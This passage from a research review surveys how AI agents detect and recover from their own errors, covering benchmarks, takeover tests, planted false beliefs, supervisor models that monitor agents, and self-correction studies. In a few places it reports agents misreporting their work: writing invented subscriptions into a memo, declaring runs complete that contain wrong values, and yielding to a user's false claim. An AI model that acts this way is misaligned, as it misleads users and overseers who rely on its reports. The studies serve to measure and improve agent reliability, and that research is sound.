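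By contrast, in 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied (72 percent), something in the run contradicted the error before the failure. In 32 of the 68, this evidence was already there when the error began. Agents acted on the evidence in 7 of the 68 runs and had it but did nothing with it in 60 (88 percent). In 41 of those 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent ever mentioned it, as in the Alex Turner run. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged.

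This is partly because the study covered only failed runs, and agents that use contrary evidence are more likely to succeed. For the same reason, it is to be expected that agents responded to a problem in 34 runs but partly removed the error in 4 and fully removed it in none. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step than the human annotators, the agent had repaired the error the annotators had marked, then failed because of a different one. The 72 percent figure is still good evidence that failed runs often contain the information needed to correct them.

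### Predicting which errors will last

Agents correct many errors without help, so a supervisor has to decide whether to step in or wait. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will correct it. Its input is the task and up to five recent steps, including screenshots.

ReCoF combines two kinds of prediction. Several small classifiers, trained on past errors and their outcomes, each give a score pⱼ for how likely the error is to last. A language model then reads the recent steps and gives a verdict a, which is 1 if it expects the error to last and 0 if not. Leaving out the rescaling of the inputs, the final probability q that the agent won't correct the error comes from

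log(q / (1 − q)) = b + c·a + dₘ + Σⱼ pⱼ × (uⱼ + (2a − 1) × vⱼ)

Here dₘ is an adjustment for the agent's model, and b, c, uⱼ and vⱼ are weights fitted to the data. The factor 2a − 1 is 1 when the language model predicts that the error will last and −1 when it doesn't. Each classifier's weight is therefore uⱼ + vⱼ in the first case and uⱼ − vⱼ in the second, so a classifier can count more in one case than in the other.

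Duan and colleagues tested ReCoF on 238 held-out desktop errors. It flagged 75 percent of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to correct, 64 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 59 percent for Kimi K2.5. The language model alone flagged 57, 57 and 44 percent. About 70 percent of ReCoF's warnings were right. The improvement is useful but uncertain for the two better agents, because their test sets contained only 23 and 18 uncorrected errors. For Kimi, ReCoF's predictions were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for predicting that every error would be corrected.

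The test also gave ReCoF the step at which the error occurred, which a supervisor would first have to find, and Duan and colleagues didn't test any interventions. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that does intervene. A second model watches coding agents and sends guidance when it detects a loop, a departure from instructions or repeated tool failures. Agents recovered after a single intervention in 91 percent of 5,194 runs, as judged by a language model. Some would surely have recovered anyway, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the guidance. Better evidence comes from a 15-day comparison in which the system was switched on for half of the live traffic. Tool failures, tokens per session and interventions by engineers all fell.

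### Finding where an error began

Timing a correction requires finding when the false belief began. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to identify the first mistake in each flawed run. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in software repair, finding 26.8 percent of these mistakes, and GPT-5.5 did best in terminal tasks, finding 32.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 found only 7.2 percent in software repair. Counting answers within three steps as correct raised GPT-5.5's score in software repair from 21.9 to 48.7 percent.

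For measuring time to correction, the size of a judge's errors matters more than its hit rate. GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error in both domains but was still off by about seven steps, more than twice the median correction time in ReInBench. Judges this inaccurate can't replace human annotators in such measurements, although they may still help find runs that people should examine.

Rahman and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Scout, with about 4 billion parameters, to label every step of a run as correct or wrong. It first learned from worked examples and then from rewards for its own attempts. Most steps in a run are correct, which makes the reward hard to design. Let R꜀ be the share of correct steps that the model labels correct, and Rᵢ the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. If the reward were the average of the two, a model that called every step correct would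 get 0.5 without finding a single mistake. For failed runs, the reward was therefore

r = 0.7 × R꜀ × Rᵢ + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0)

The product is zero for a model that gives every step the same label. The second term still rewards that model for recognising that a run failed, even if it can't yet find the mistake.

Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger models. When it also chose among several finished attempts at each task, success rates rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on terminal tasks, from 75.6 to 78.0 percent on software repair, and from 50.1 to 53.2 percent on biological data analysis, which Scout wasn't trained on. These gains come from discarding flawed attempts, so they don't mean that any agent corrected itself sooner. The method also assumes that discarded attempts do no lasting damage, which is true in a sandbox but not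 for an agent that sends messages or changes shared files.

Catching an error while the run is still going is harder. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs and judge whether the error had already become unrecoverable. Its positive judgments were right 82 percent of the time, but it identified at most 28.8 percent of the unrecoverable cases and seldom gave any advance warning. It did better when given the task's requirements, because many errors are visible only when compared with the user's request.

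### Why the recovery rates differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions. Suppose an agent makes three errors, corrects the first two, and fails the task because of the third. Duan and colleagues would count two recoveries from three errors. Rahman and colleagues would count only the first mistake, and no recovery because the task failed. Wang and colleagues would record only the third, uncorrected error.

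| Study | Errors counted | Meaning of recovery | Runs | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | All that annotators found | The error or its obstacle is gone | Successful and failed | 54.8% (desktop), 32.8% (web) |
| Rahman and colleagues | The first mistake in a run | The agent solves the task | Successful and failed | 30.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | The earliest fault that led to failure | A response removes the error | Failed only | None |

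*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counts all the errors in 50 failed runs, some from the same collection that Wang and colleagues used. Three annotators agreed on 381 errors. Each run had one decisive error, and agents repaired 205 of the other 331, or 61.9 percent. Counting the decisive errors as unrepaired lowers the share to 54 percent, almost the same as for desktop tasks in ReInBench. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks and models differ and the annotators often disagreed about what had happened to an error. But the result shows that agents can correct most of their errors and still fail because of a single uncorrected one.

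A successful run can also contain errors that the agent never corrected. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found at least one faulty claim in 205 of 212 successful coding runs. The two runs with the most faulty claims, 128 each, both solved their tasks. Some of the claims did no harm because the final code didn't depend on them. If the first mistake in a run is harmless in this way, Rahman and colleagues count a recovery even though the agent corrected nothing. Conversely, some agents in ReInBench corrected every annotated error but still failed the task, and the stricter definition would not count this as recovery.

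The choice of runs also affects the figures. The 30.5 percent recovery rate from Rahman and colleagues leaves out 588 failed runs in which annotators found no single first mistake, often because the failure had built up gradually. Counting these as failures to recover would lower the rate to about 20 percent. The mix of tasks matters too. Terminal runs outnumbered software repair runs by more than three to one, and giving the two domains equal weight would raise the rate to about 45 percent.

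Finally, the agents differed. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, later recovered from only 18.7 percent of its wrong steps in customer-service and tool-use tasks, as judged by a larger model. Many of the agents in the three main studies used models from 2025. The gap of 20 percentage points between two Claude models on the same desktop tasks suggests that current agents correct a larger share of their errors, but not that they correct them faster, since both models took a median of two steps.

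## Tests that start an agent from a known error

In a takeover test, researchers restore a run at a chosen point after an error whose position they already know, and let an agent continue from there. They can repeat the test from the same point, changing one condition at a time. In ordinary runs, annotators have to look for errors afterwards, and different agents make different errors.

### How a takeover test works

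Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, describe a run that could serve as the starting point for such a test. A user asked an agent to find all the recurring charges in a bank account, write a memo listing the most expensive ones, and post about them on a professional network. At step 4 the agent saw a page with seven automatic payments but opened none of them. At step 14, having looked only at the user's investments, it concluded that it had dealt with the charges, and it left the bank's site. It wrote four invented subscriptions into the memo at step 32, saved the memo at step 54 and published the post at step 64.

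To build a test from such a run, researchers first find the root cause. Hu and colleagues define this as the earliest action that the agent never undoes and without which it could still have completed the task. Here it is step 14, which is also the onset of the false belief. The researchers then correct any unrelated mistakes before that step, so the history contains only one error.

Next, the researchers reset the computer to its starting state and replay the recorded actions to a chosen depth, which is the number of steps after the root cause. At depth 25, the replay would stop at step 39, when the invented list is in the memo but not yet saved. The researchers check that the restored state matches the recorded one, then hand control to an agent, which receives the earlier steps as its own history. They score whether the agent acknowledges that something went wrong earlier and whether it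 completes the task.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier test of this kind, with shorter delays of 0, 1, 3 and 5 steps. Its 1,216 cases were built from failed desktop runs. When the delay rose from 1 step to 5, the success rate fell from 46.1 to 33.5 percent for Qwen3-VL-Plus and from 16.5 to 11.2 percent for GPT 5.1. Replayed steps counted toward the 50-step limit, so the longer delay left agents four fewer steps, but that probably doesn't explain a fall of more than a quarter. If the same errors appear at each delay, as the design suggests, the fall is evidence that errors become harder to correct with time, which a survival curve alone can't show.

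Bu and colleagues also found that an agent can recover from errors more often without noticing many more of them. GPT 5.1 recognised 33.9 percent of the errors at takeover. When a separate model handled the clicking, recognition was almost unchanged at 34.6 percent, but success at depth 1 rose from 16.5 to 44.2 percent. They judged recognition only immediately after takeover, so their test doesn't measure how long it takes.

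The method depends on accurate labels and faithful replay. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a takeover benchmark for phone agents, points out that a wrong root-cause label moves the starting point of every test built on it. Its automatic labelling therefore favours precision (90.8 percent) over finding every error. For 15 of its 80 human-verified cases, the benchmark uses saved snapshots because replay was too unreliable.

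The agent also has to continue in a live environment. *The Replay Gap* (2026) reports that after an early switch from one model to another, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74 to 77 percent of cases. Without a switch, the figures were 35 and 6 percent. Scoring the new model against the rest of the old recording would therefore mostly test it in situations it never reached. It also follows that a new model may escape an error by choosing a different action, without noticing the error.

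### Longer delays in OS-RecoveryEval

Hu and colleagues extended the delay to 25 steps in the OS-RecoveryEval benchmark. Six agents attempted 184 tasks in a simulated personal workspace with up to 17 applications. Each agent tried every task three times, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three attempts failed, which left 619 failures. They built 2,250 takeover states from these failures, at depths of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps. Each agent then took over its own failures, and a run counted as a recovery only if it met every requirement of the task.

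| Agent | Failures | Takeover states | Became aware | Mean latency (steps) | Recovered, no hint | Recovered, told an error exists | Recovered, told where it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 27 | 69 | 37.7% | 9.3 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51 | 139 | 33.1% | 12.1 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 59 | 175 | 30.9% | 12.4 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 149 | 613 | 28.1% | 42.1 | 4.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
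| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 167 | 571 | 19.8% | 30.3 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 166 | 683 | 20.2% | 33.4 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

The recovery rates are far below the 54.8 percent that Duan and colleagues found for desktop tasks, but the two results could both be correct, because OS-RecoveryEval contains only errors that an agent had already failed to correct, on tasks that it had failed three times. This selection also makes the agents hard to compare with each other. GPT 5.5 completed 85 percent of the tasks from a clean start, so its 27 failures come from the tasks it found hardest.

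The errors were mostly hard to see. Misreading a screen or the progress made so far caused 36.1 percent of the failures, flawed plans caused 21.2 percent, and slips such as clicking the wrong button caused only 19.1 percent. In the rest, the agent stopped too early or ran out of steps. The median error went unnoticed for 17 steps, and 60 percent of errors became apparent only at the last step. Not all of the errors were false beliefs, since an agent can run out of steps without believing anything false.

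Without a hint, agents acknowledged an earlier problem in 19.8 to 37.7 percent of their runs. A language model judged this from the agents' reasoning and agreed with human labels in 92 percent of 245 runs. An agent that repaired an error without mentioning it would not count as aware.

The mean latency ranges from 9.3 to 42.1 steps, but it covers only runs that began at depth 0 and in which the agent became aware of the error, so it understates the delay. For GPT 5.5, the mean is based on at most 27 runs. If awareness at depth 0 was close to the overall rates, each agent recognized the error in fewer than half of its runs, so the median time to recognition is undefined.

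The agents recovered without a hint less often as depth increased, and none of the six did so at depth 25. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, recovered from 15 of 51 states at depth 0, 2 of 11 at depth 20 and none of 7 at depth 25. Hu and colleagues attribute the final drop to zero largely to missing evidence, because the agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots and the one showing the error was gone by depth 25.

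There are too few recoveries to establish a sudden collapse between depths 20 and 25. Across all agents, there were 5 recoveries from 247 states at depth 20 and none from 180 at depth 25. If those five recoveries were distributed at random among the 427 states, all five would be at depth 20 about 6 percent of the time. The three strongest agents had only 19 states between them at depth 25, so their lack of recoveries is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 15 percent. There is better evidence for a gradual decline, from 7.8 percent of all states at depth 0 to 2.0 percent at depth 20. This decline partly reflects a changing mix of errors, since only errors that stayed hidden long enough could supply a deeper state.

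### Detecting, locating and repairing

To find out where recovery fails, Hu and colleagues started an agent from each of the 2,250 states three times, with a different prompt each time. The first prompt told the agent to continue and complete the task. The second added that an earlier step contained an error that had caused the task to fail. The third also gave the step, the application and the type of error.

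Agents recovered from 102 states without a hint, 145 when told that an error existed, and 226 when also told where and what it was. The first hint produced 43 of the 124 extra recoveries, or 35 percent, and the added details produced the rest. Hu and colleagues conclude that locating the error is the main bottleneck in diagnosis.

Repair may be the greater obstacle overall. Even with the most detailed hint, the three strongest agents failed in 58 to 69 percent of their states. In 1,539 states the error had spread across at least two applications, and no agent recovered from one of these without returning to the application where the error began. For these states, the recovery rate is therefore a product:

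recovery rate = share of runs that return to the source × share of those runs that repair the error

| Hint | Return to the source | Repair after returning | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 10.2% | 3.4% |
| An error exists | 39.0% | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| Step, application and type | 93.0% | 9.7% | 9.0% |

With the detailed hint, almost every agent returned to the right place, but only about 10 percent of those runs recovered. However, 83 percent of the takeover states came from the three weaker agents, which completed at most 18 percent of the tasks from a clean start. Some of their failed repairs probably reflect a general inability to do the task.

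The most useful hint also depended on the kind of error. At depth 0, agents recovered from 33 execution slips with or without hints, because a misplaced click leaves a visible trace. Telling agents that an error existed added 15 recoveries, including 13 from perception errors, which they corrected by looking again at details they had misread. Telling them where the error was added another 23, including 19 from flawed plans. No agent recovered from a flawed plan without a hint. Agents rarely recovered from stopping too early or running out of steps, with only two recoveries even under the most detailed hint.

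### Training on examples of recovery

Agents usually learn from successful demonstrations, which contain few mistakes to repair. To test whether practice at recovery would help, Hu and colleagues built OS-RecoveryTrain, a training set of 8,577 recoveries. They chained existing desktop tasks so that later tasks needed results from earlier ones, and ran a reference solution to get the correct value at every step. When an agent failed, a program could find the root cause by comparing the run with the reference.

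They restored each error and gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B up to 24 attempts to repair it, with increasingly specific hints. If all of these failed, a stronger model had one attempt. They kept the first repair that passed the final check and removed the hints, so the model would learn to make the repair from the history alone.

After training, the same model became aware in 31.9 percent of its takeover runs, up from 19.8 percent, and recovered in 10.3 percent, up from 0.4 percent. It also recovered from 14.9 percent of Kimi-K3's failures, compared with 12.0 percent for Kimi-K3 itself, a much stronger model. Its success rate from a clean start rose from 9.2 to 24.5 percent. Training on an equal amount of successful demonstrations raised that rate to only 13.8 percent and left recovery unchanged, so the recovery gain came from the examples of repair, not just from more training.

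The trained model still rarely recovered from older errors. It recovered from 16.2 percent of its own states at depth 0 and 5.0 percent at depth 15, but from none at depth 20 or 25. On Kimi-K3's failures, it recovered from none at depth 15 or beyond, although Kimi-K3 itself had recovered from 2 of 22 at depth 15 and 1 of 16 at depth 20.

Hu and colleagues trained another variant on chained tasks that they hadn't verified. It recovered from 13.0 percent of its states, more than the main model, but became aware of the error less often (23.8 percent) and completed only 17.2 percent of tasks from a clean start. They attribute this to indiscriminate resets. Going back and redoing earlier work helps in this test, where every history contains an error, but causes damage when the work was right. Measuring unnecessary resets would require takeovers from histories without an error.

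### Failing to find, use or deliver the evidence

The hints in OS-RecoveryEval inform an agent about its error but don't give it the correct facts. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) first recorded a wrong answer that a model gave to a question without searching. They then placed that answer in a new conversation, as something the model had already said or as a claim by the user, and varied the evidence the model received.

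Some errors lasted because the agent never found or opened the evidence. Two agents, built on Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, searched a collection of about 100,000 documents. In one set of runs, the Qwen3.5 agent repeated its wrong answer ten times. The page with the correct answer appeared in its search results in eight of those runs, but the agent opened it in only three. The Nemotron agent repeated its wrong answer 21 times, and the page never appeared in its search results.

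Better search results did not help much. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the agents found 8.6 percentage points more of the relevant documents, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with an uncertainty range from −5 to 6. In a separate test on about 25 questions, Pagadala and colleagues put the right page at the top of the first results, but each agent still opened a decisive source in fewer than half of its runs. If the preview omits the fact that matters, an agent that doesn't open the page hasn't seen the contrary evidence.

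To test whether models use evidence they have, Pagadala and colleagues turned off search and supplied passages containing the answer. Three of four models were about as accurate with a confident wrong answer already in the conversation as without one, but Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2 to 57.2 percent. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 points for gpt-oss. However, gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user (8.3 versus 4.7 percent), which means it dropped the false claim without correcting it in those cases.

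Finally, an agent may have the evidence and fail to finish. With search switched on again, the researchers gave the agents a decisive passage at the start. Compared with an uninformative passage, this raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and then returned nothing. When it did give an answer that the scoring program could read, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. (The program rejected answers in bold type, and accepting them would have raised the number of correct runs from 21 to 25.)

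Nemotron's empty answers don't show what it still believed. These failures need different remedies. An agent that doesn't open pages needs better access to evidence, and one that never stops searching needs a rule for when to stop. The search tests were small, and the false answer was only a sentence in the conversation. The agents hadn't acted on it, so they had no damage to repair.

### Planting a false belief or changing the world

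Researchers can also create the error themselves by changing a fact after an agent has read it, so that a true belief becomes false during the run. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) did this in *EnvOS*. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment, and the location of a session changed after the booking site had displayed it. The agent booked correctly in 0 of 16 cases when the site showed nothing more, 2 of 16 when it showed a reminder and a link to the original record, and 15 of 16 when it showed the new location.

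Nothing in the agent's context contradicted the old location, so the zero doesn't show that the agent ignored evidence. The delay came before the first contrary evidence, and the agent could have ended it only by checking again. In an insurance task where a payment limit changed, Opus 5 checked again and succeeded in all 10 cases without help. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10 without help and in 9 of 10 when the site displayed the current policy again. Opus 5 may have checked in the insurance task but not the clinic task because the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic instructions had no equivalent.

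A planted change can go wrong, so Kadu and colleagues checked that it happened only once and only after the site had shown the old value, and that a scripted agent could still complete the task. They also tested their scoring on deliberately corrupted records. It rejected all 26 in one set but missed 14 of 39 in another set from an external generator.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, planted false statements in the history instead. They froze runs just after an agent had changed a database. They then either kept the message confirming the change or replaced it with one reporting failure, and separately set the database to its state before or after the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each combination, with these success rates:

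| Message in the history | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Reports failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A false report of success lowered the success rate by 17 points, and a false report of failure lowered it by 10. False reports of failure also led to duplicated work. When the original change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent when the message was true. Part of the effect may come from the wording, because only the failure message was explicit about whether any data had changed.

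In another experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used 319 points at which an agent had stored a wrong value. Agents got 66 percent of the remaining items right when a note identified the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51 percent when the note was uninformative. But when the researchers rewrote the history as though the agent had stored the right value, the share fell from 50 to 44 percent. Agents could see the right value in both cases. An agent may skip a step that its history marks as done, but the rewritten history also reduced success on items that it didn't mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this.

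*Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes tests in which researchers altered an agent's own notes during otherwise successful runs. When they altered a plan right after the agent had written it, the agent adopted the false version without objection. It often noticed a false fact that they planted later, because the source of the original fact was still in its context.

### What natural and planted errors can show

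Natural errors are better evidence than planted ones of what agents get wrong in practice. Bu and colleagues found that existing training data contained too many simple slips and too few of the planning errors that agents make, and planted errors can have the same bias. For example, the database experiment planted false reports of success, but in the unaltered runs behind it, all 72 changes that the software confirmed had really taken place. By contrast, agents declared 1,074 of the runs behind the stored-value experiment complete, and 393 of those contained a wrong value that the software had confirmed as set.

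Planted errors are better than natural failures for establishing causes, because researchers know exactly when the error began and what evidence the agent had, and they can run the same task without the error. With natural failures, an annotator has to judge when the error began, and the sample contains only errors that persisted. Planting errors avoids this selection, so researchers can also measure how often an agent corrects an error at the first opportunity.

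A natural false belief also grows out of the agent's own reasoning, which may make it more convincing to the agent than an inserted sentence. Pagadala and colleagues compromised by replaying a model's own wrong answer. *ParaRecover* (2026) uses both kinds of error in one benchmark, natural ones for realism and inserted ones for variety and controlled difficulty.

What counts as recovery can also depend on how researchers created the error. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) started from successful runs, pushed the agent off course, and tested whether it could restore the earlier state. To check for hidden damage, they replayed the remaining actions of the successful run to see whether the task still succeeded. Agents rarely restored the state unprompted, but did so more than ten times as often when given that state as an explicit goal. This is a strict test of undoing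 damage, but an agent that found another valid route to the goal would fail it, even though Duan and colleagues would count that agent as recovered.

Most of these results are success rates, not correction times. A takeover test could supply both, because the researchers know when the error began and can record when the agent recognises it, when the agent repairs it and when the run ends. With those records, Hu and colleagues could replace their average latency with a survival curve.

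## Whether models can find their own mistakes

In OS-RecoveryEval, the best agent acknowledged an earlier problem in only 38 percent of its takeover runs. Research on self-correction helps explain why. In a typical test, a language model answers a question and is then allowed to revise its answer.

Self-correction can be intrinsic or feedback-based. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has only its own work to reread. In feedback-based self-correction, it also receives outside information about the answer, such as a failed test, a tool's error message or a user's objection. An agent needs both abilities. A mistyped command usually produces an error message, but an agent that misreads a bank page gets no such signal and has to suspect the mistake before it can look for it.

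### Early results, 2023 to 2024

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an evaluator judged each of an agent's attempts at a task. If an attempt failed, a language model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, which the agent could read on its next try. In a text-based simulation of household chores, agents completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of retries.

Without the reflections, the agent often failed because it falsely believed it was holding an object that it had never picked up, and it acted on this belief for many steps. Reflexion eliminated almost all of these failures, but the agent had a lot of help. A fixed rule flagged any attempt that took more than 30 actions or repeated the same action with the same result more than three times. The harness then reset the simulated house, so the agent had no damage to repair. On factual questions, the evaluator compared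 each answer with the correct one.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested models without such help. They asked models to answer, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer.

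| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopped when right | Revised unaided, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

A model that stops at a right answer can't lower its score, because it has no chance to change that answer to a wrong one. Unaided, GPT-3.5 changed more maths answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. But the effect varied with the task. In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger found that unaided reflection improved results on one set of factual questions and worsened them on another.

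*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and explained much of the conflict between studies. Several positive results depended on feedback based on the correct answers, or on a weak first prompt that left easy mistakes to fix. Under fair conditions, no study had shown that prompting alone made models correct themselves on general tasks. Models did correct their mistakes when they had reliable outside feedback or were fine-tuned on large datasets. They could revise an answer once they had good feedback, but they couldn't produce that feedback themselves.

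The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. Some of an agent's beliefs are similarly easy to check. An agent can find out whether a file exists with one command, but it may need many to check whether a plan is sound.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method for training models directly to correct their own mistakes. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 percent of a set of maths problems at the first attempt. The researchers then told it that there might be an error and asked for a second attempt. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6 percent of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8 percent, so its accuracy fell by 11.2 points. It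 fixed about one in ten of its wrong answers and abandoned three in ten of its right ones, a very high rate of false alarms in the terms of change detection.

After fine-tuning on examples of corrections, models scored at most 1.8 points higher on their second attempts than on their first. They mostly learned to leave their answers unchanged. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of wrong answers but worse at correcting the new wrong answers it produced.

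SCoRe therefore used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts. The first stage trained the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewarded both answers, with a bonus for improvement between them. The training turned the loss of 11.2 points between attempts into a gain of about 4.4.

### The same error in someone else's words

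A model that doesn't correct an error may be unable to detect it, or may be able to detect it but fail to respond. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by placing identical errors in two positions. In one, the user's message contained the question and a wrong answer. In the other, the model's own reply began with the wrong answer, as though the model had just written it, and the model continued from there. In an example with 1 + 1 = 3, the model corrected the user but ended its own reply without mentioning the error.

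Let A(user) be the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite an error in the user's message, and A(own) the share when the error is in its own reply. Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − A(own) / A(user)

It is 0 if the error's position makes no difference and 1 if the model never overcomes the error in its own reply. A negative value means the model does better with its own errors.

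The test has three sets of errors. The first contains 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, the second has 1,313 school maths problems with a planted mistake in the working, and the third has 448 problems with mistakes that language models made on their own. Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5 percent. The effect also appeared in closed models, at 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, and outside maths, with an average of 62.8 percent on tests of logic and object tracking.

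Several changes reduced the blind spot. The simplest, adding the word "Wait" after the error, reduced it by 89.3 percent on average without any training. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced it by 76.0 percent.

Tsui also changed the models' internal activity directly. In two small models, Tsui recorded the activity h at the last token of each error and averaged the difference between the two positions:

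d = average of (h(own) − h(user))

Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processed an error in its own reply made the model correct more errors, while a random change of the same size generally did not. But adding "Wait" hardly changed the activity along d. Corrections therefore seem to depend on at least two separate mechanisms, one that responds to whose turn the error is in and another that certain words can trigger.

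Every answer in the test contained an error, so the test can't show how many right answers a model would abandon after "Wait". Huang and colleagues found that asking models to review their answers often made them abandon right ones. Moving the error from the model's own answer to the user's message also changes more than who appears to have written it, because the model then starts a fresh reply. Tsui therefore limits the claim to the error's role in the conversation.

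The biggest limitation is that the models hadn't made these errors. Tsui ran a further test with errors that models had made and left uncorrected. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them, even though the errors were presented as the user's. Tsui treats this as the minimum share of its own errors that a model knows enough to catch.

### Mistakes in using tools

*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison in a setting closer to the work of agents. Its benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, has 968 annotated conversations in which an assistant uses software tools, covering 10 domains and 88 tool interfaces. The researchers inserted both user errors and assistant errors into the conversations. A model has to diagnose errors in a conversation between other parties (the critique task) or detect and repair mistakes that the conversation presents as its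 own (the self-reflection task).

The 12 models tested reliably identified errors made by the user but struggled with errors made by the assistant. Their performance also fell sharply from critique to self-reflection. This matches the direction of Tsui's result, in a setting where mistakes are actions and not just sentences. However, in the self-reflection task the model must also repair the error, so the two tasks may differ in difficulty as well as in who made the error.

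Outside feedback helps with tool use if it is specific. In *ToolCritic* (2025), people judged revisions by Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. When the model reflected on its own work, 13.5 percent of the revisions became correct and 27.0 percent missed an error. With full feedback from a separate checker, the figures were 26.7 and 11.1 percent. With feedback that only identified an error, 11.1 percent became correct. The groups were small, but OS-RecoveryEval showed the same pattern with stronger models, which benefited more from details about an error than from being told that one existed.

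An agent can recognise a failure without understanding it. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agents explained a failed run and then faced the same kind of situation again. Nearly all of them could tell that the run had failed, so recognising the failure did not predict which agents would avoid it the second time. Agents that also identified the failing step and its cause avoided the failure significantly more often. Agents that found the right step but not the right cause tended to do worse, perhaps because they then changed the wrong thing.

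### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them with rewards for reaching correct results. They often revise an earlier step as they reason, without a second prompt. In Tsui's test, reasoning models had a small and sometimes negative blind spot. When a model's own reply contained the error, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer in 56.7 percent of cases, compared with 90.8 percent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's rate to 90.2 percent, so it had most of the necessary ability but often failed to use it.

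The improvement was uneven. On the hardest maths problems, a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning overcame errors in its own reply almost as often as errors in the user's message. On the trivial questions, it overcame 91 percent of the errors in the user's message but only 46 percent of those in its own reply.

The early finding that models can't correct their reasoning unaided is therefore out of date for problems like these. It is less clear how far this change extends to tasks without a definite answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight leading models to write valid items for a scientific test, criticise their own work and revise it. The first attempts contained about one valid item on average, and revision helped only modestly. The reasoning models had no advantage.

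More thinking can also make a model persist in a mistake. *CCTU* (2026) tested tool use under complex rules, with a program that gave detailed feedback whenever a model broke one. Thinking mode helped some models correct more violations, but others corrected fewer. The paper attributes the decline to models sticking with a wrong approach while they reason. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected 52.8 percent of its errors in thinking mode. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at correcting its errors than the other models.

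Training for success on long tasks doesn't necessarily improve recovery either. *ReflectPO* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors Qwen3-8B made but barely changed the share it recovered from. Adding examples of recovery to the training raised that share by a further 2.5 percentage points. If a model corrects more mistakes while it thinks, the mistakes left in its actions may also be harder, because it has already fixed the easy ones before they could appear in the log.

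### Why models miss their own errors

Tsui attributes this to a shortage of visible corrections in training data. People who write example answers for training models usually leave out their false starts. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in the datasets that developers use for this training. The median per example was zero in four common datasets without reasoning, and 30 and 170 in two collections of output from reasoning models. The difference is very large, although these words are only a rough sign of correction and longer texts naturally contain more of them.

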